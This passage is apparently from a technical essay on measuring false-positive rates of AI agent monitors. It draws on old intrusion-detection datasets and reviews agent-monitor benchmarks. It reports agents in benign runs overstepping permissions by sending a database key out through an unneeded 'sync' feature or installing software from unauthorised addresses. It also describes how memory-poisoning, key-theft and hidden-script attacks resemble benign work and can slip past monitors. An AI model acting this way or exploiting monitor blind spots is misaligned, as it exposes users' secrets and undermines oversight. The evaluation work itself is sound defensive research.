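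McHugh also thought the simulated base had implausibly little traffic. He estimated from the file sizes that it averaged about 9 to 51 kilobits a second on four of the 1998 training days. At Portland State University, one building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits a second, and the engineering school, with about 1,000 machines, averaged about 10 megabits a second. The 1999 traffic came to about 411 megabytes a day, or roughly 40 kilobits a second. If the mix of traffic stays the same, false alarms should rise in proportion to its volume, so ten a day at the 1999 rate would correspond to about 125 a day in the Portland State building and 2,500 across the engineering school.

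For this reason McHugh objected to counting false alarms per day. Altering the timestamps in the recording could change the figure to any value, even with the same detector. He traced the unit to speech research in the 1970s, where a military customer had an idea of how many alarms a listener could handle. He accepted that an operator's workload matters, but a daily count can't be used to predict false alarms at another site unless the evaluators state the volume and mix of traffic that produced it.

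McHugh had no real traffic to run the detectors on, so he could not say how wrong the false-alarm figures were. He asked whether the artificial conditions mattered and answered, "Perhaps and perhaps not." But he thought the burden of proof lay with the evaluators, and that until they had validated the background traffic, the false-alarm results deserved little weight. He exempted the finding that the detectors missed most new attacks, because it hardly depends on the background traffic.

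### The evaluators' defence

Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000), in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, warn that false-alarm rates measured on their traffic may not represent the rates at any real site. They attribute the low rates to the traffic's small volume and steadiness, and to the three weeks of training data the groups had for tuning. The companion report on the same test cautions against misinterpreting the low figures. The evaluators defended the volume as typical of Air Force traffic in 1998, and it also kept the files small enough to send over the internet.

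They also listed ten ways their traffic resembled that of the real base, including the number of daily connections for each major service, the variation over the day, and how often people mistyped their passwords. Another of the ten, which bears directly on McHugh's main objection, was the frequency of the keywords that the Air Force's own detection system, ASIM, looked for. The evaluators set that frequency in emails, remote logins and file transfers so that false alarms would be about as common as ASIM's had been in operation.

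The evaluators tried to match real false alarms, but only those of a keyword-based system. A detector that reads packet headers responds to different features, so the tuning gives no reason to expect a realistic number of false alarms from it. Similarly, checking a staged test of agent monitors against only one monitor gives no reason to expect a realistic number of false alarms from others.

The evaluators' remaining argument was that a shared dataset allows a fair comparison. Researchers can all test their detectors on the same labeled traffic and retest a detector after changing it. Real traffic rarely allows this, because its owners usually can't release it. Even if the absolute rates are wrong, the ranking of the systems might be right.

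They planned to check the false-alarm rates on live traffic, and they built a successor to the simulation. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann describe this successor, LARIAT, in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*. It was a test network that researchers could run in their own laboratories. Users could adjust the volume and mix of traffic, but the sessions were similar to those of 1999. The 1999 simulation had already matched the main services' shares of real traffic fairly well, but the sessions of each type were too tidy, as an experiment at the Florida Institute of Technology soon showed.

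### Mahoney and Chan's experiment

Mahoney and Chan (2003, *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*) became suspicious of the success of anomaly detectors they were developing on the Lincoln data. One detector caught many attacks because the "time to live" field, a counter that drops by one each time a packet passes through a router, was one lower in attack packets than in background packets. The attacks did not require this difference. It probably arose because the attacks and the background traffic came from different physical machines, the arrangement that had made the attacks easy to label.

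To test how well a detector could do by relying on such clues, they built one that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It looks at one byte of the packet that opens each connection, records which values occur in attack-free training traffic, and afterwards raises an alarm at any value it has not seen before. The best version, which read the third byte of the sender's address, detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official test had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks within their scope and were allowed up to 100 false alarms.

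Mahoney and Chan then added real traffic to both the training and the test data. The version that had caught 79 attacks now caught none and raised no false alarms, presumably because every possible value had already appeared in the training data. A version that used part of the destination port still caught 4 attacks, but its false alarms rose from 0 to 1,664.

The real traffic was recorded from the main server of the university's computer science department over ten weeks in late 2002. Comparing it with the attack-free simulated traffic showed why the one-byte detector had done so well.

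| Feature of incoming traffic | Distinct values, simulated | Distinct values, real |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time to live | 9 | 177 |
| Window size (how much data the sender can accept) | 7 | 523 |
| First four bytes of connection options | 1 | 103 |
| Web browser or other web client | 5 | 807 |
| Version of the SSH remote-login program | 1 | 32 |
| Name a mail sender gives in its HELO greeting | 3 | 1,839 |

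The real sample was larger for most of these features, which accounts for some of the difference. Sample size can't explain the last row, however, because the real data contained fewer mail requests than the simulated data (12,911 against 18,241).

Half of the simulated senders appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, while 53% of the real ones appeared only in the second half of the recording. A detector that learns a list of normal senders would soon complete it on the simulated traffic but never on the real traffic. An address new to the detector was a strong sign of attack in the simulation, but on the university's server it usually belonged to a new visitor.

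The real traffic also contained the crud that McHugh had found lacking in the simulation. About 0.45% of packets were fragments, and about 0.02% had a wrong checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect corrupted data. Some web requests contained "Connection" misspelled with three n's, and 0.1% of mail requests contained binary garbage. Mahoney and Chan found none of this in the simulated traffic they checked. A simulated flood attack called smurf stood out in the Lincoln data because its packets had wrong checksums. Mahoney and Chan considered this a mistake in the simulation, since a real smurf attack should not produce wrong checksums. The mistake helped detectors only because the background traffic had no wrong checksums.

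Their remedy was to add real traffic to the simulation. They mixed it in hour for hour, shifting its timestamps so that it seemed to arrive at Eyrie during the test, and left the simulated background in place. They could do this because the values of any field in the merged traffic are simply all those that occur in either source. If r is the number of distinct values, with S for simulated, R for real and M for merged, then

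max(r_S, r_R) ≤ r_M ≤ r_S + r_R.

With 29 simulated senders and 24,924 real ones, the merged traffic has between 24,924 and 24,953 senders, so it is practically as varied as the real traffic alone. Mixing doesn't work where there is no real traffic of the relevant kind. The university server had no traffic from telnet, an old remote-login service, so mixing could not improve the simulated telnet sessions. Mahoney and Chan also adjusted the detectors where necessary to keep them from learning separate models for real and simulated traffic.

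They then ran four of their own anomaly detectors with the official limit of 100 false alarms. For each detection, they checked whether the feature that revealed the attack was plausibly related to it. For example, an unfamiliar sender is a plausible clue to a break-in on a password-protected service, but not to an attack on a public website. They admit that their guidelines for plausibility are somewhat subjective. The table shows how many of the 177 attacks each detector found, with the number of plausible detections in brackets.

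| Detector | Simulated traffic only | With real traffic added |
|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 (31) | 23 (19) |
| ALAD | 47 (16) | 12 (10) |
| LERAD | 87 (49) | 30 (25) |
| NETAD | 128 (61) | 41 (27) |

Each detector lost between 55% and 74% of its detections. SPADE, a detector by another developer, had never caught many attacks. In a setting that used the sender's address, its detections fell from 6 to 1 or 2 with 200 false alarms allowed.

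Across the four detectors in the table, mixing in real traffic cut implausible detections from 156 to 25, so it removed most of the artefacts. But plausible detections also fell, from 157 to 81, even though these attacks had not changed and the clues were sound. This happened partly because a detector has to become less sensitive to stay within the same limit on false alarms when the benign traffic is messier. LERAD, for example, tests its rules on a final stretch of attack-free training data and discards any that raise an alarm. It discarded 10% to 20% of its rules on simulated traffic and half of them once real traffic was present. The tidy benign data had therefore inflated the true-positive rate even for attacks that the detectors caught for good reasons.

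Part of this loss may come from the volume of traffic rather than its messiness. After filtering, the mixed data contained nearly twice as many packets as the simulated data alone, so a detector needed roughly half the false-alarm rate per packet to stay within the same budget of 100 false alarms. McHugh's objection to daily counts applies here too. Volume can't explain why the one-byte detector went from 0 to 1,664 false alarms, though. It had no budget to meet, and extra traffic of the same kind would have produced far fewer.

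The size of the drop is uncertain for other reasons too. The real traffic came from a single server and was about three years newer than the simulation. It also contained attacks, including 33 suspicious web requests that Mahoney and Chan found by hand. An anomaly detector that trains on attacks may learn to treat them as normal, which would lower its detection count. Mahoney and Chan also expected a smaller effect on signature detectors, which look for patterns of known attacks and don't have to learn what is normal.

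Their results partly support the evaluators' claim that the data were good enough for comparisons. The four detectors in the table rank in the same order on both sets of traffic. But the absurd one-byte detector, with 79 detections on simulated traffic, would have beaten both PHAD and ALAD there, and it caught nothing with real traffic. The ranking holds only among detectors that benefit about equally from the artefacts.

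No one appears to have repeated the experiment on the 18 systems in the official test. In his lecture slides *Pyrite or gold?*, McHugh (2004) estimated that if those systems suffered similar losses, the DARPA programme's results would be only about half as good as reported. He added that several of the systems had run into difficulties when people tried to deploy them. This is consistent with his estimate, but the slides give no details, and systems can fail in deployment for many reasons.

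### Later network datasets

The Lincoln data spread widely in spite of these problems. More than 160 sites had downloaded them by the time Haines and colleagues described LARIAT, and Mahoney and Chan still considered them the largest public benchmark in 2003. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson observed that working networks rarely used machine learning for intrusion detection, despite all the research on it.

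Newer datasets have similar faults. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review of the field, finds that most benchmarks still use synthetic traffic or traffic from a test network. Two popular ones, CIC-IDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, contain labelling errors and unrealistically separate attacks from benign traffic in time. A detector that can infer when an event occurred could use that separation to tell them apart without learning anything about attacks. The review links these flaws to poor performance on working networks.

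It also discusses MAWIFlow, a benchmark of real traffic with samples from 2011 to 2021. The traffic changes over the years, but for privacy reasons it lacks complete labels. Researchers still face much the same choice as Lincoln Laboratory did in 1998, between realistic benign traffic with uncertain labels and simulated traffic with reliable ones.

*ConCap* (2025), which presents a tool for generating attack traffic, recommends that researchers without access to a real network generate only the attacks and take benign traffic from a public recording of a large network, since nobody can recreate such a network in a laboratory. Mahoney and Chan reached nearly the same conclusion 22 years earlier. This compromise brings back the risk that made Lincoln Laboratory reject inserted attacks. When attacks and benign traffic come from different sources, a detector may learn to tell the sources apart,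 as it could at Eyrie by using the time-to-live field.

### What carries over to agent monitors

The detectors that Mahoney and Chan tested had learned what was normal from the simulated traffic itself. A language model used as an agent monitor often has not been trained on the benign runs in the test. It therefore cannot learn that an irrelevant field always has the same value in harmless runs, and is less likely to exploit such an artefact. This protection weakens if a developer trains a classifier on the staged runs, or keeps rewriting the monitor's instructions until it scores well on them. The monitor could then tell harmless runs from attacks by a difference as small as the name of a tool's input, as detectors could with the time-to-live field in the simulated traffic.

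A language model monitor may well flag odd but benign actions in use, such as disabling a certificate check, even if no benign run in the test contained them. Leaving such cases out of the test could affect the FPR even more than it did for some of the network detectors. Detectors trained on messy traffic learned to tolerate it and missed more attacks as a result. A monitor with fixed instructions and a fixed threshold doesn't learn this tolerance, so it would keep flagging the odd cases.

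The size of the losses in the Florida experiment is a poor guide to agent monitors, since the detectors and the data were so different, but the methods are easier to reuse. Anyone with even a modest sample of real sessions could count the distinct commands, options and error messages in it and in the staged runs, then check whether the staged count levels off while the real one keeps growing. A deliberately simple detector is also an easy test. If a classifier that sees only tool names can separate harmful from benign runs, a good score for a serious monitor on the same data proves very little.

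Real and staged material are harder to mix in agent trajectories than in network traffic. A packet sent to a university server can pass for traffic to a fictional Air Force base once its timestamp is changed. A trajectory refers throughout to a particular project, its files and the user's request, so a monitor could easily tell a recorded session from a staged one. A tester who needs just the false-positive rate can leave out the attacks and run the monitor only on recorded sessions.

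Someone must then decide which of the flags are false. Real activity isn't all benign, as the 33 suspicious requests on the university server illustrate, and McHugh pointed out that whether a flag is false can depend on local rules. The 1998 test did not describe the base's security policy, and he argued that without one, it is a matter of opinion whether a hostile-looking action is an intrusion. The 1999 test did state a policy, but it was so loose that it may have permitted actions that a stricter site would count as intrusions. In an agent's session, the equivalent of the policy is whatever the user and the operator have authorised, and a recording doesn't always contain all of it.

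## Experiments with benign runs staged for the test

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing permissions by staging the benign work themselves. They write a task, give it to an agent in a test environment and record what the agent does. They know exactly what they allowed, the data contain nobody's private code or passwords, and they can produce as many runs as they can afford. However, the mix of benign activity depends on which tasks they thought of, and small details of the setup can greatly change the false-positive rate.

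### Matching benign runs to an attack set

MonitoringBenchHonest, the source of the bottom row in the table of four counts, is a set of 550 benign trajectories. Its makers gave Claude Opus 4.5 116 tasks from BashArena, a collection of command-line tasks for agents. Each run continued until the agent finished or reached a step limit. The makers called a run benign if the agent had received only the ordinary task, without instructions to also do something harmful.

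To limit artefacts, the researchers produced the benign runs with the same model that had produced the older attack runs, and matched the number of benign runs to the number of attack runs for each task. If a task had appeared mostly among the attacks, a detector could have used the task itself as a sign of an attack.

The makers then looked for differences between the finished benign and attack runs. Besides the mismatch between "command" and "cmd" described earlier, they found that every benign run ended with a call to "submit", the tool that hands in the finished work, but only 78% of the attack runs did. Any run without that call had to be an attack, so they deleted the call from all the runs.

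Other differences remain in the released set.

| Average per run | Benign runs | Attack runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 24.4 | 27.0 |
| Shell commands | 17.7 | 21.8 |
| File-editor calls | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Python calls | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Characters of text | about 31,000 | about 27,500 |

The benign runs have fewer calls but more text, mainly because the agent used the file editor more and each editor call returns about 4,000 characters. An editing step had also removed redundant checks from the attack runs. Adding steps to the benign runs would have evened out the number of calls but widened the gap in text, so the researchers left both differences in place. Python calls are rare in both sets, but the benign runs contain 187 and the attack runs 22. A Python call is therefore a fairly good sign that a run is benign, even though using Python is no safer than using the shell.

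Such hints matter here because the makers want others to use the set to test trained classifiers, which can learn them.

Matching the benign runs to the attack runs also made them less realistic. Modern agents often issue several tool calls at once, but the researchers switched this off because the older attack runs didn't use it. A monitor in use would therefore have to handle batches of calls that were absent from the test. The mix of tasks also follows the attack set rather than the work that developers give their agents. Removing artefacts makes the comparison between attacks and benign runs fairer, but it gives no reason to expect the same false-positive rate in use.

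### Twelve suspicious runs

The agent sometimes strayed from its task, as in the 12 runs that the makers screened out. Nine of those runs involved a database key, and they came from only five tasks. In some of them, the agent added an unnecessary "sync" or "upload" feature that also sent the key.

The makers replaced these runs to avoid mislabelled items. The argument is strongest for the three runs in which the agent installed software from unauthorised addresses. This exceeded the agent's permissions, so the runs weren't benign. The argument is weaker for runs in which the agent merely used a key it didn't need. Some operators would permit that, which would make the run a hard benign case, the kind a test of false positives needs most.

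Either way, an operator who gives Claude Opus 4.5 such tasks should expect some runs that look suspicious. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, found 12 of 550 runs (2.2%) suspicious, although nobody had asked the agent to misbehave. It had read descriptions of the harmful side tasks in the attack set, which may have made it quicker to suspect them. But a reviewer would still have to investigate each alert, and would probably find clumsiness rather than sabotage.

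Six language models served as monitors on the final set. The last column of the table shows what each FPR would have been if the 12 original runs had stayed in the set and the monitor had flagged all of them. This is an upper limit, since a monitor might not have flagged them all.

| Monitor | False positives | Benign runs judged | FPR | FPR with the 12 runs also flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 547 | 2.4% | 4.6% |
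| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17 | 550 | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 42 | 550 | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 65 | 550 | 11.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 112 | 550 | 20.4% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 173 | 549 | 31.5% | 33.7% |

The 12 runs could nearly double Kimi K3's false-positive rate but would barely change GPT-5.6 Luna's. Screening by suspicion most distorts the results of the monitors with the lowest rates, because they have few other false positives. It could even change their ranking. DeepSeek V4 Flash would have had a lower rate than Kimi K3 if Kimi K3 had flagged all 12 runs and DeepSeek had flagged none.

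GPT-5.6 Sol is the extreme case because, with the same instructions and a threshold of 7, its FPR on the final set would be about zero. The makers had already removed every run it would flag. They also intend the set to be used for choosing thresholds, and a threshold chosen on screened runs will tend to be too low for unscreened ones. Releasing the 12 runs as a separate group, with the permissions for each task, would let others calculate the FPR with and without them.

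Even without this adjustment, the highest rate in the table is 13 times the lowest, on almost the same runs. An operator could reasonably conclude that GPT-5.6 Luna, at this threshold, would raise far too many false alarms on work of this kind. There are too few independent runs to rank the two best monitors. Each task has about five runs, and the same agent probably handles a task similarly each time. If runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.2, the 550 runs are equivalent to about 310 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3 is roughly 1.2% to 4.7%. Three of Kimi K3's verdicts are also missing. A system that blocks whenever its monitor fails to answer would have stopped those runs too, raising the rate to 2.9%.

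### Looking something up before sending an email

A worse problem is a benign set that leaves out an entire kind of ordinary work. The detector in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* has this problem, which its author has documented in detail. The attack works only if the agent looks up a planted note in its memory and then sends an email. The detector therefore examines the number and order of the agent's tool calls, but not the email's text or recipient.

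The author first tested the detector on 2,520 sessions, all involving a planted note. The attack succeeded in 1,919 and failed in 601. The detector's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.99. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The failed attacks were an easy comparison because in 320 of the 601, a defence had removed the agent's tool for reading individual notes, so the agent could not read one and then send an email. A rule that checks only for this sequence has an AUC of 0.956. The detector's high score therefore mostly shows that it can tell sessions where the agent read a note from sessions where it didn't.

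The 2,520 sessions also varied little. The detector describes each session by 19 features, such as the number of lookups, and the sessions had only 22 different combinations of values. A plain table of those combinations matched the detector's AUC. When the test contained only combinations absent from the training data, accuracy fell to the level of always guessing the more common outcome.

In the later test on 4,160 harmless sessions, lookups before an email accounted for every false alarm. The FPR was 57.6% in the half of the sessions that required the agent to consult its memory and 24.7% in the half that let the agent choose. These are averages over 13 models, and individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models usually checked their memory first, and the detector flagged 76% to 100% of their sessions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent the email without checking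 and caused no false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't send any emails, so its sessions provide no evidence about false alarms.

Looking up a deadline or a contact before writing to a colleague is ordinary work, but it produces the same list of tool calls as the attack. The two differ in the content of the note and where the email goes, both of which the detector was designed to ignore.

The false-positive rate also depends on details that a tester might not think to vary. It was 0% when the agent's memory was empty and between 52% and 58% when the memory held one, three or five facts. The models' habits also changed with the memory tool. GPT-4.1 never looked anything up first when it had to request notes by their exact names, but did so in 82.5% of harmless sessions when it could search its memory by meaning. Changing only the memory tool could therefore raise the false-positive rate from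 zero to very high.

Such rates leave the detector with very low precision. The author calculates that with a TPR of 98% and a prevalence of 1%, precision would be 3.85% at the lower of the two average FPRs, or about 25 false alarms for every attack detected. At the higher FPR it would be 1.69%. If one session in a thousand contained an attack, precision at the lower FPR would be 0.4%. The AUC of 0.99 did not reflect this problem because it measured how well the detector separated successful attacks from failed ones.

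### A repair that worked only on the test data

One fix is to raise an alarm only when an email leaves the organisation. This rule raised no false alarms on the harmless sessions, but only because every task told the agent to write to its own team. An external address therefore identified the attacks, just as a new sender's address did in the simulated network traffic.

The author then staged 200 harmless sessions in which the agent had a legitimate reason to write to a client, supplier or auditor. The agents completed 129 of these emails, and a check on the recipient alone flagged all of them. As the author points out, this was certain in advance because every email was external. The more informative test flagged an external email only if the agent had also consulted its memory first. It still flagged 58 of the 129, or 45%.

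An earlier version of the paper recommended using the detector as a first filter, followed by a check on the recipient. The author has withdrawn that advice and doesn't claim to have found a combination that works. A monitor that reads the email and understands the task might do better, but the author did not test one.

### Small faults in the staging

Other tests by the same author show how easily a setup error can change the result. In one, GPT-5.1 had to look up a contact in its memory and send an email. The author had stored the contact as "preferred_contact", but the agent looked up "preferred_contact_email". Every lookup failed and the agent sent nothing, so the sequence that triggers the detector could not occur. If the author had missed the error, the test would have shown no false alarms. After the correction, the sequence appeared in all 100 sessions.

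A staged test can also contain much less variety than its design suggests. Another experiment was designed with 36 scenarios, but the program that built the benign sessions ignored most of the settings that distinguished them, so only two different situations remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro consulted its memory before sending an email in 53 of 60 benign sessions, or 88.3%. If the 60 sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 77.8% to 94.2%. With a sample size of two, one for each situation, the interval widens to 26.4% to 99.4%, which is too wide to be of much use. Counting the distinct situations in the finished data, rather than the sessions, would reveal this fault.

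Even with a sound setup, repeating an experiment may produce a different false-positive rate. When the author collected one group of harmless sessions again later, the detector's false-positive rate differed by a factor of about 44. The detector had not changed, but the agent completed a different share of its tasks. Neither collection recorded which version of the model the provider was running, so it is unclear whether an update was responsible. A staged false-positive rate may hold only for the version of the agent that produced the runs.

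Tests that use simple messages can also miss false alarms. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) found a wide range of thresholds that caused no false alarms on their synthetic benign messages, but that range disappeared once benign messages contained code.

### Alarms on safe runs

Some researchers instead start from a monitor's alarms and count how many were false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, cited earlier for its range of 39.4% to 57.9%, found that 239 of 510 alarms (47%) were false.

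These figures are one minus the precision, not false-positive rates, so they depend on how many harmful runs the benchmark contains.

The share of a monitor's alarms that are false can vary widely between benchmarks. For the monitor AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, 122 of 269 alarms (45%) were false on TraceSafe, compared with 213 of 2,427 (9%) on Agent-SafetyBench. Agent-SafetyBench may contain a larger share of harmful runs, or its safe runs may be easier to recognise. The alarm counts alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include the safe runs that the monitor let pass.

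The study is more useful for what it shows about choosing benign data. Its results support the earlier warning that safe runs a monitor lets pass may not resemble those it wrongly flags. For each pair of dataset and monitor, the researchers had 40 known-safe runs that the monitor had let pass.

When the researchers ranked the alarms by how closely they resembled the average known-safe run, the AUC for separating false alarms from real ones was 0.58. False alarms resembled the known-safe runs only slightly more than real alarms did. The monitors' own scores did about as badly, with an AUC of 0.55. The full method did better, with an AUC of 0.62, but was still far from separating the two cleanly.

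A benign test set drawn only from runs that a monitor let pass makes its false-positive rate look too low, but adding many runs that it wrongly flagged can make the rate look too high. The test set will similarly bias the measured rate of a second monitor that tends to flag the same runs, which is another reason to be cautious about screening benign data with a language model.

Confirmed false alarms are still useful as hard benign cases, and better ranking helps reviewers find more of them in the same time. A reviewer with time to inspect only 27 of the 510 alarms would have found about 23 false ones using the full method and 12 using the monitors' own scores. A tester could add those cases to a staged set, but would then need ordinary sessions to estimate how often such work occurs.

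### Comparing staged runs with real sessions

A tester with even a small private sample of real sessions can use it to check a much larger staged set. One way is to mix the staged and real runs, train a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and measure its AUC on the rest. All runs from one project should go into the same part, because otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising projects it has already seen.

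An AUC near 1 means that the staged and real sessions differ, but the difference may not affect the false-positive rate. Real sessions contain project names, dates and blanked-out passwords that staged ones lack, and the classifier will detect them, so the tester needs to check which features it used. If it used dates, removing them and repeating the check is enough. If it used failed commands, repeated attempts or the use of administrator rights, the staged runs probably lack the kinds of event that monitors flag. The tester can reduce irrelevant clues by giving the classifier only such events, without names or free text.

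An AUC near 0.5 is less reassuring than it seems. The classifier may simply be too weak to notice a difference, and even a perfect one will score close to 0.5 if the missing work is rare. Suppose that a share ε of real sessions belongs to kinds that the staged set lacks, and that the rest are indistinguishable from staged ones. A perfect classifier recognises the missing kinds every time and has to guess about everything else, so

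AUC = ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × ½ = ½ + ε/2.

In the invented example from earlier, odd work makes up 3% of the benign work in use. A staged set with no odd work would give an AUC of only 0.515, which most testers would take as proof that the set is realistic. But with the flag rates in that example, the staged FPR would be 0.05%, a tenth of the 0.50% FPR in use.

By the same reasoning, if two sets of benign runs are identical except for a share ε of each, a monitor's FPR can differ between them by at most ε. If ε is 3%, this limit is useful for a monitor with a measured FPR of 30%, where three percentage points matter little. But for a monitor with a measured FPR of 0.5%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.5%. To guarantee the 0.5% figure to within 0.1 percentage points, the sets could differ in no more than one run in a thousand, and a small sample can't establish that.

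When the staged set does contain every kind of work but in the wrong shares, the classifier can help to correct the result. Suppose it was trained on equal numbers of staged and real runs, and gives each staged run a well-calibrated probability s of being real. The tester can then weight each staged run by

s / (1 − s).

Staged runs that resemble common real work get more weight, and those that resemble nothing in the real sample get very little. Reweighting can't make up for work that is missing from the staged set. A few runs with very large weights can also dominate the estimate, and a large staged set then provides little more information than those few runs.

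A more direct check is to run the monitor on both sets and compare its scores. This ignores differences that don't affect the monitor, and it can reveal a problem before the monitor flags anything. If staged runs rarely score above 3 but many real ones score 5 or 6, a threshold of 7 might give no false alarms on either set. The real sessions would still be much closer to the threshold, so a slight change in the work or the monitor could produce many false alarms. However, the result applies only to the monitor tested, since a different one may react to something else in the same sessions.

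None of these checks can establish whether the real sessions were benign. If some contain harmful actions, the monitor will rightly give them high scores, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the staged runs are too tidy. The checks also can't show that the permissions in a staged task are realistic. A staged agent may run the same commands as a real one and fail in the same ways, but the researcher has usually written down clearly what it is allowed to do. A real developer may ask the agent to "clean up the old servers" and leave it to decide which ones she means.

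## Tests built from odd commands and ambiguous permissions

Some researchers build tests from benign cases that are hard to judge. They write requests whose permissions take careful reading, or pair a harmful command with a harmless one that looks identical. These tests show which kinds of work a monitor gets wrong, and often why. But they contain a much larger share of difficult cases than an agent meets in ordinary use, so a monitor's false-positive rate can be many times higher on them than in practice.

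Other tests include almost no difficult benign work. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) uses a benchmark of 313 cases, but only 54 of them are normal operations, such as read-only queries and file changes inside the agent's workspace. Fifty-four cases are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, and they don't show how a system handles more unusual benign work.

### Kinds of work that trip monitors

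The table lists kinds of benign work that caused false positives in tests or that closely resemble harmful actions.

| Benign work | Why it looks suspicious | What would make it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Installing software with administrator rights | Attackers also seek these rights | The user did not allow it |
| Reading a key that the task requires | Theft of a key starts the same way | The agent sends the key elsewhere |
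| Trying another route after a command fails | An agent evading a safeguard does the same | The failure was a deliberate restriction |
| Restarting a production service | A mistake could affect customers | The service belongs to another team |
| Running a project's own script | The command doesn't reveal what the script does | The script also deletes source files |
| Acting on permission that someone passed on | The link to the original approval is indirect | The permission has expired |
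| Checking stored notes before sending an email | Attacks through the agent's memory follow the same steps | The notes contain a planted instruction |
| Using security documentation | It names password files and contains encoded text | The text tells the agent to send passwords away |

Work of this sort is fairly common in command-line tasks. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, under security rules like those of a cautious company. The strictest rules removed administrator rights, limited network access to approved addresses and made most of the file system read-only. Under these rules, the benchmark's own solutions worked for only 50 tasks. The researchers wrote compliant solutions for another 32 and found that the remaining seven were impossible.

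44% of the original solutions depended on actions the rules forbade. A monitor that flagged every such action would raise many false alarms on these tasks. The share is probably lower in everyday development, because Terminal-Bench agents normally work on disposable machines where any action is allowed.

Restrictions can also cause odd behaviour. Nobody told the agents about the rules, so they saw only that some commands failed. Some agents retried, some looked for a workaround, and some gave up. An agent that tries another route after a permission error may be troubleshooting, but its record looks much like that of an agent evading a control. A company that tightens its security could therefore raise its monitor's false-positive rate without changing the monitor or the tasks.

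### Suspicious words and commands

Many false positives occur because monitors flag words or commands regardless of their purpose. *SkillGate* measured false positives on 1,500 benign skill files from public repositories. ClawVet, a scanner with 54 hand-written patterns, flagged 756 of them, an FPR of 50.4%. Cisco's SkillScanner flagged 261, or 17.4%. The paper's own system flagged 17 on average, or 1.13%.

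The scanners raise false alarms on legitimate documentation because it is full of the security vocabulary that their patterns match. A malicious skill may name the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep access keys in order to get the agent to steal them, while a setup guide names the same file to explain how to log in. Likewise, a command that adds a line to a shell's start-up file can keep malicious software running after a restart, but it is also a standard step in installing developer tools.

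The paper's own system also starts with patterns, and its 530 patterns alone would flag 27.1% of the benign files. A language model then reads the passages around each match and clears nearly all the harmless ones. It also clears some malicious files, which lowers the number caught from 135 of 150 to about 115. Most of the remaining false alarms involve base64, a way of writing data as plain text. Attackers use it to hide commands, but it also appears in ordinary code examples.

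The rival scanners' false-positive rates depend on their thresholds, which *SkillGate* set for the best F1 score rather than the fewest false alarms. At a stricter setting, SkillScanner's FPR was 1.27%, but it caught only 6.7% of the malicious files. The paper's own system raised 7, 24 and 20 false alarms in three runs on the same 1,500 files.

Unlike the other tests in this section, this one used real benign files that nobody had selected for difficulty. Its false-positive rates should therefore be closer to those in actual use, although it gives popular and obscure skills equal weight. Some of the "benign" labels may also be wrong, since a published file isn't necessarily harmless. The paper cites a report that about a fifth of the skills in one public registry were malicious.

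Trained classifiers can make similar mistakes even on routine work. In its strictest configuration, the system in *Parallax* blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions (36%). Fourteen of these blocks came from a classifier for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The classifier misjudged file writes, deletions, emails and web requests, each time with a confidence of 1.00. It was trained on injection text rather than agents' tool calls, so its training had not covered the format of these actions. The default configuration skips this classifier for the kinds of action it tends to misjudge, and it blocked none of the 50.

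A developer who sells an agent monitor reported a similar problem with it in August 2026. The monitor blocked 50.0% of harmful sessions and 48.8% of matching benign ones. Its rules relied on signs such as sudo, writes to system folders and changes to files that keep a program running after a restart. The rule against gaining extra rights flagged 33 harmful sessions and 33 benign ones. After the developer gave these rules less weight, the monitor blocked 4.7% of the benign sessions but only 9.1% of the harmful ones.

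The developer concluded that the rules had been detecting ordinary administration. This is one person's account of their own product, and the developer admits that an accompanying paper gives two different results for the same measurement. But the explanation is plausible, since harmful and harmless sessions both involve administrator rights.

However, a matched test can make such rules look less useful than they are, because its benign sessions are designed to resemble the harmful ones and so use sudo about as often. Suppose that half of harmful sessions use sudo but only 2% of ordinary benign sessions do (both figures are invented). A flag on sudo would then multiply the odds that a session is harmful by 25. If 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, precision would still be only about 0.25%, so the flag alone would be a poor reason to block anything, but it could be a good reason to have a more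 careful monitor review the session.

### Scripts with hidden effects

Even a monitor that considers a command's purpose may be unable to tell what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 102 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent receives the same request and runs the same command, for example "./run.sh" to deploy a small project. In the dangerous version, the script also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. In the safe version, which the researchers call a twin, the script does only what the user asked, so blocking the command is a false positive.

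| System | Harmful commands blocked | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Caper, the researchers' own system | 84.3% | 1.0% |

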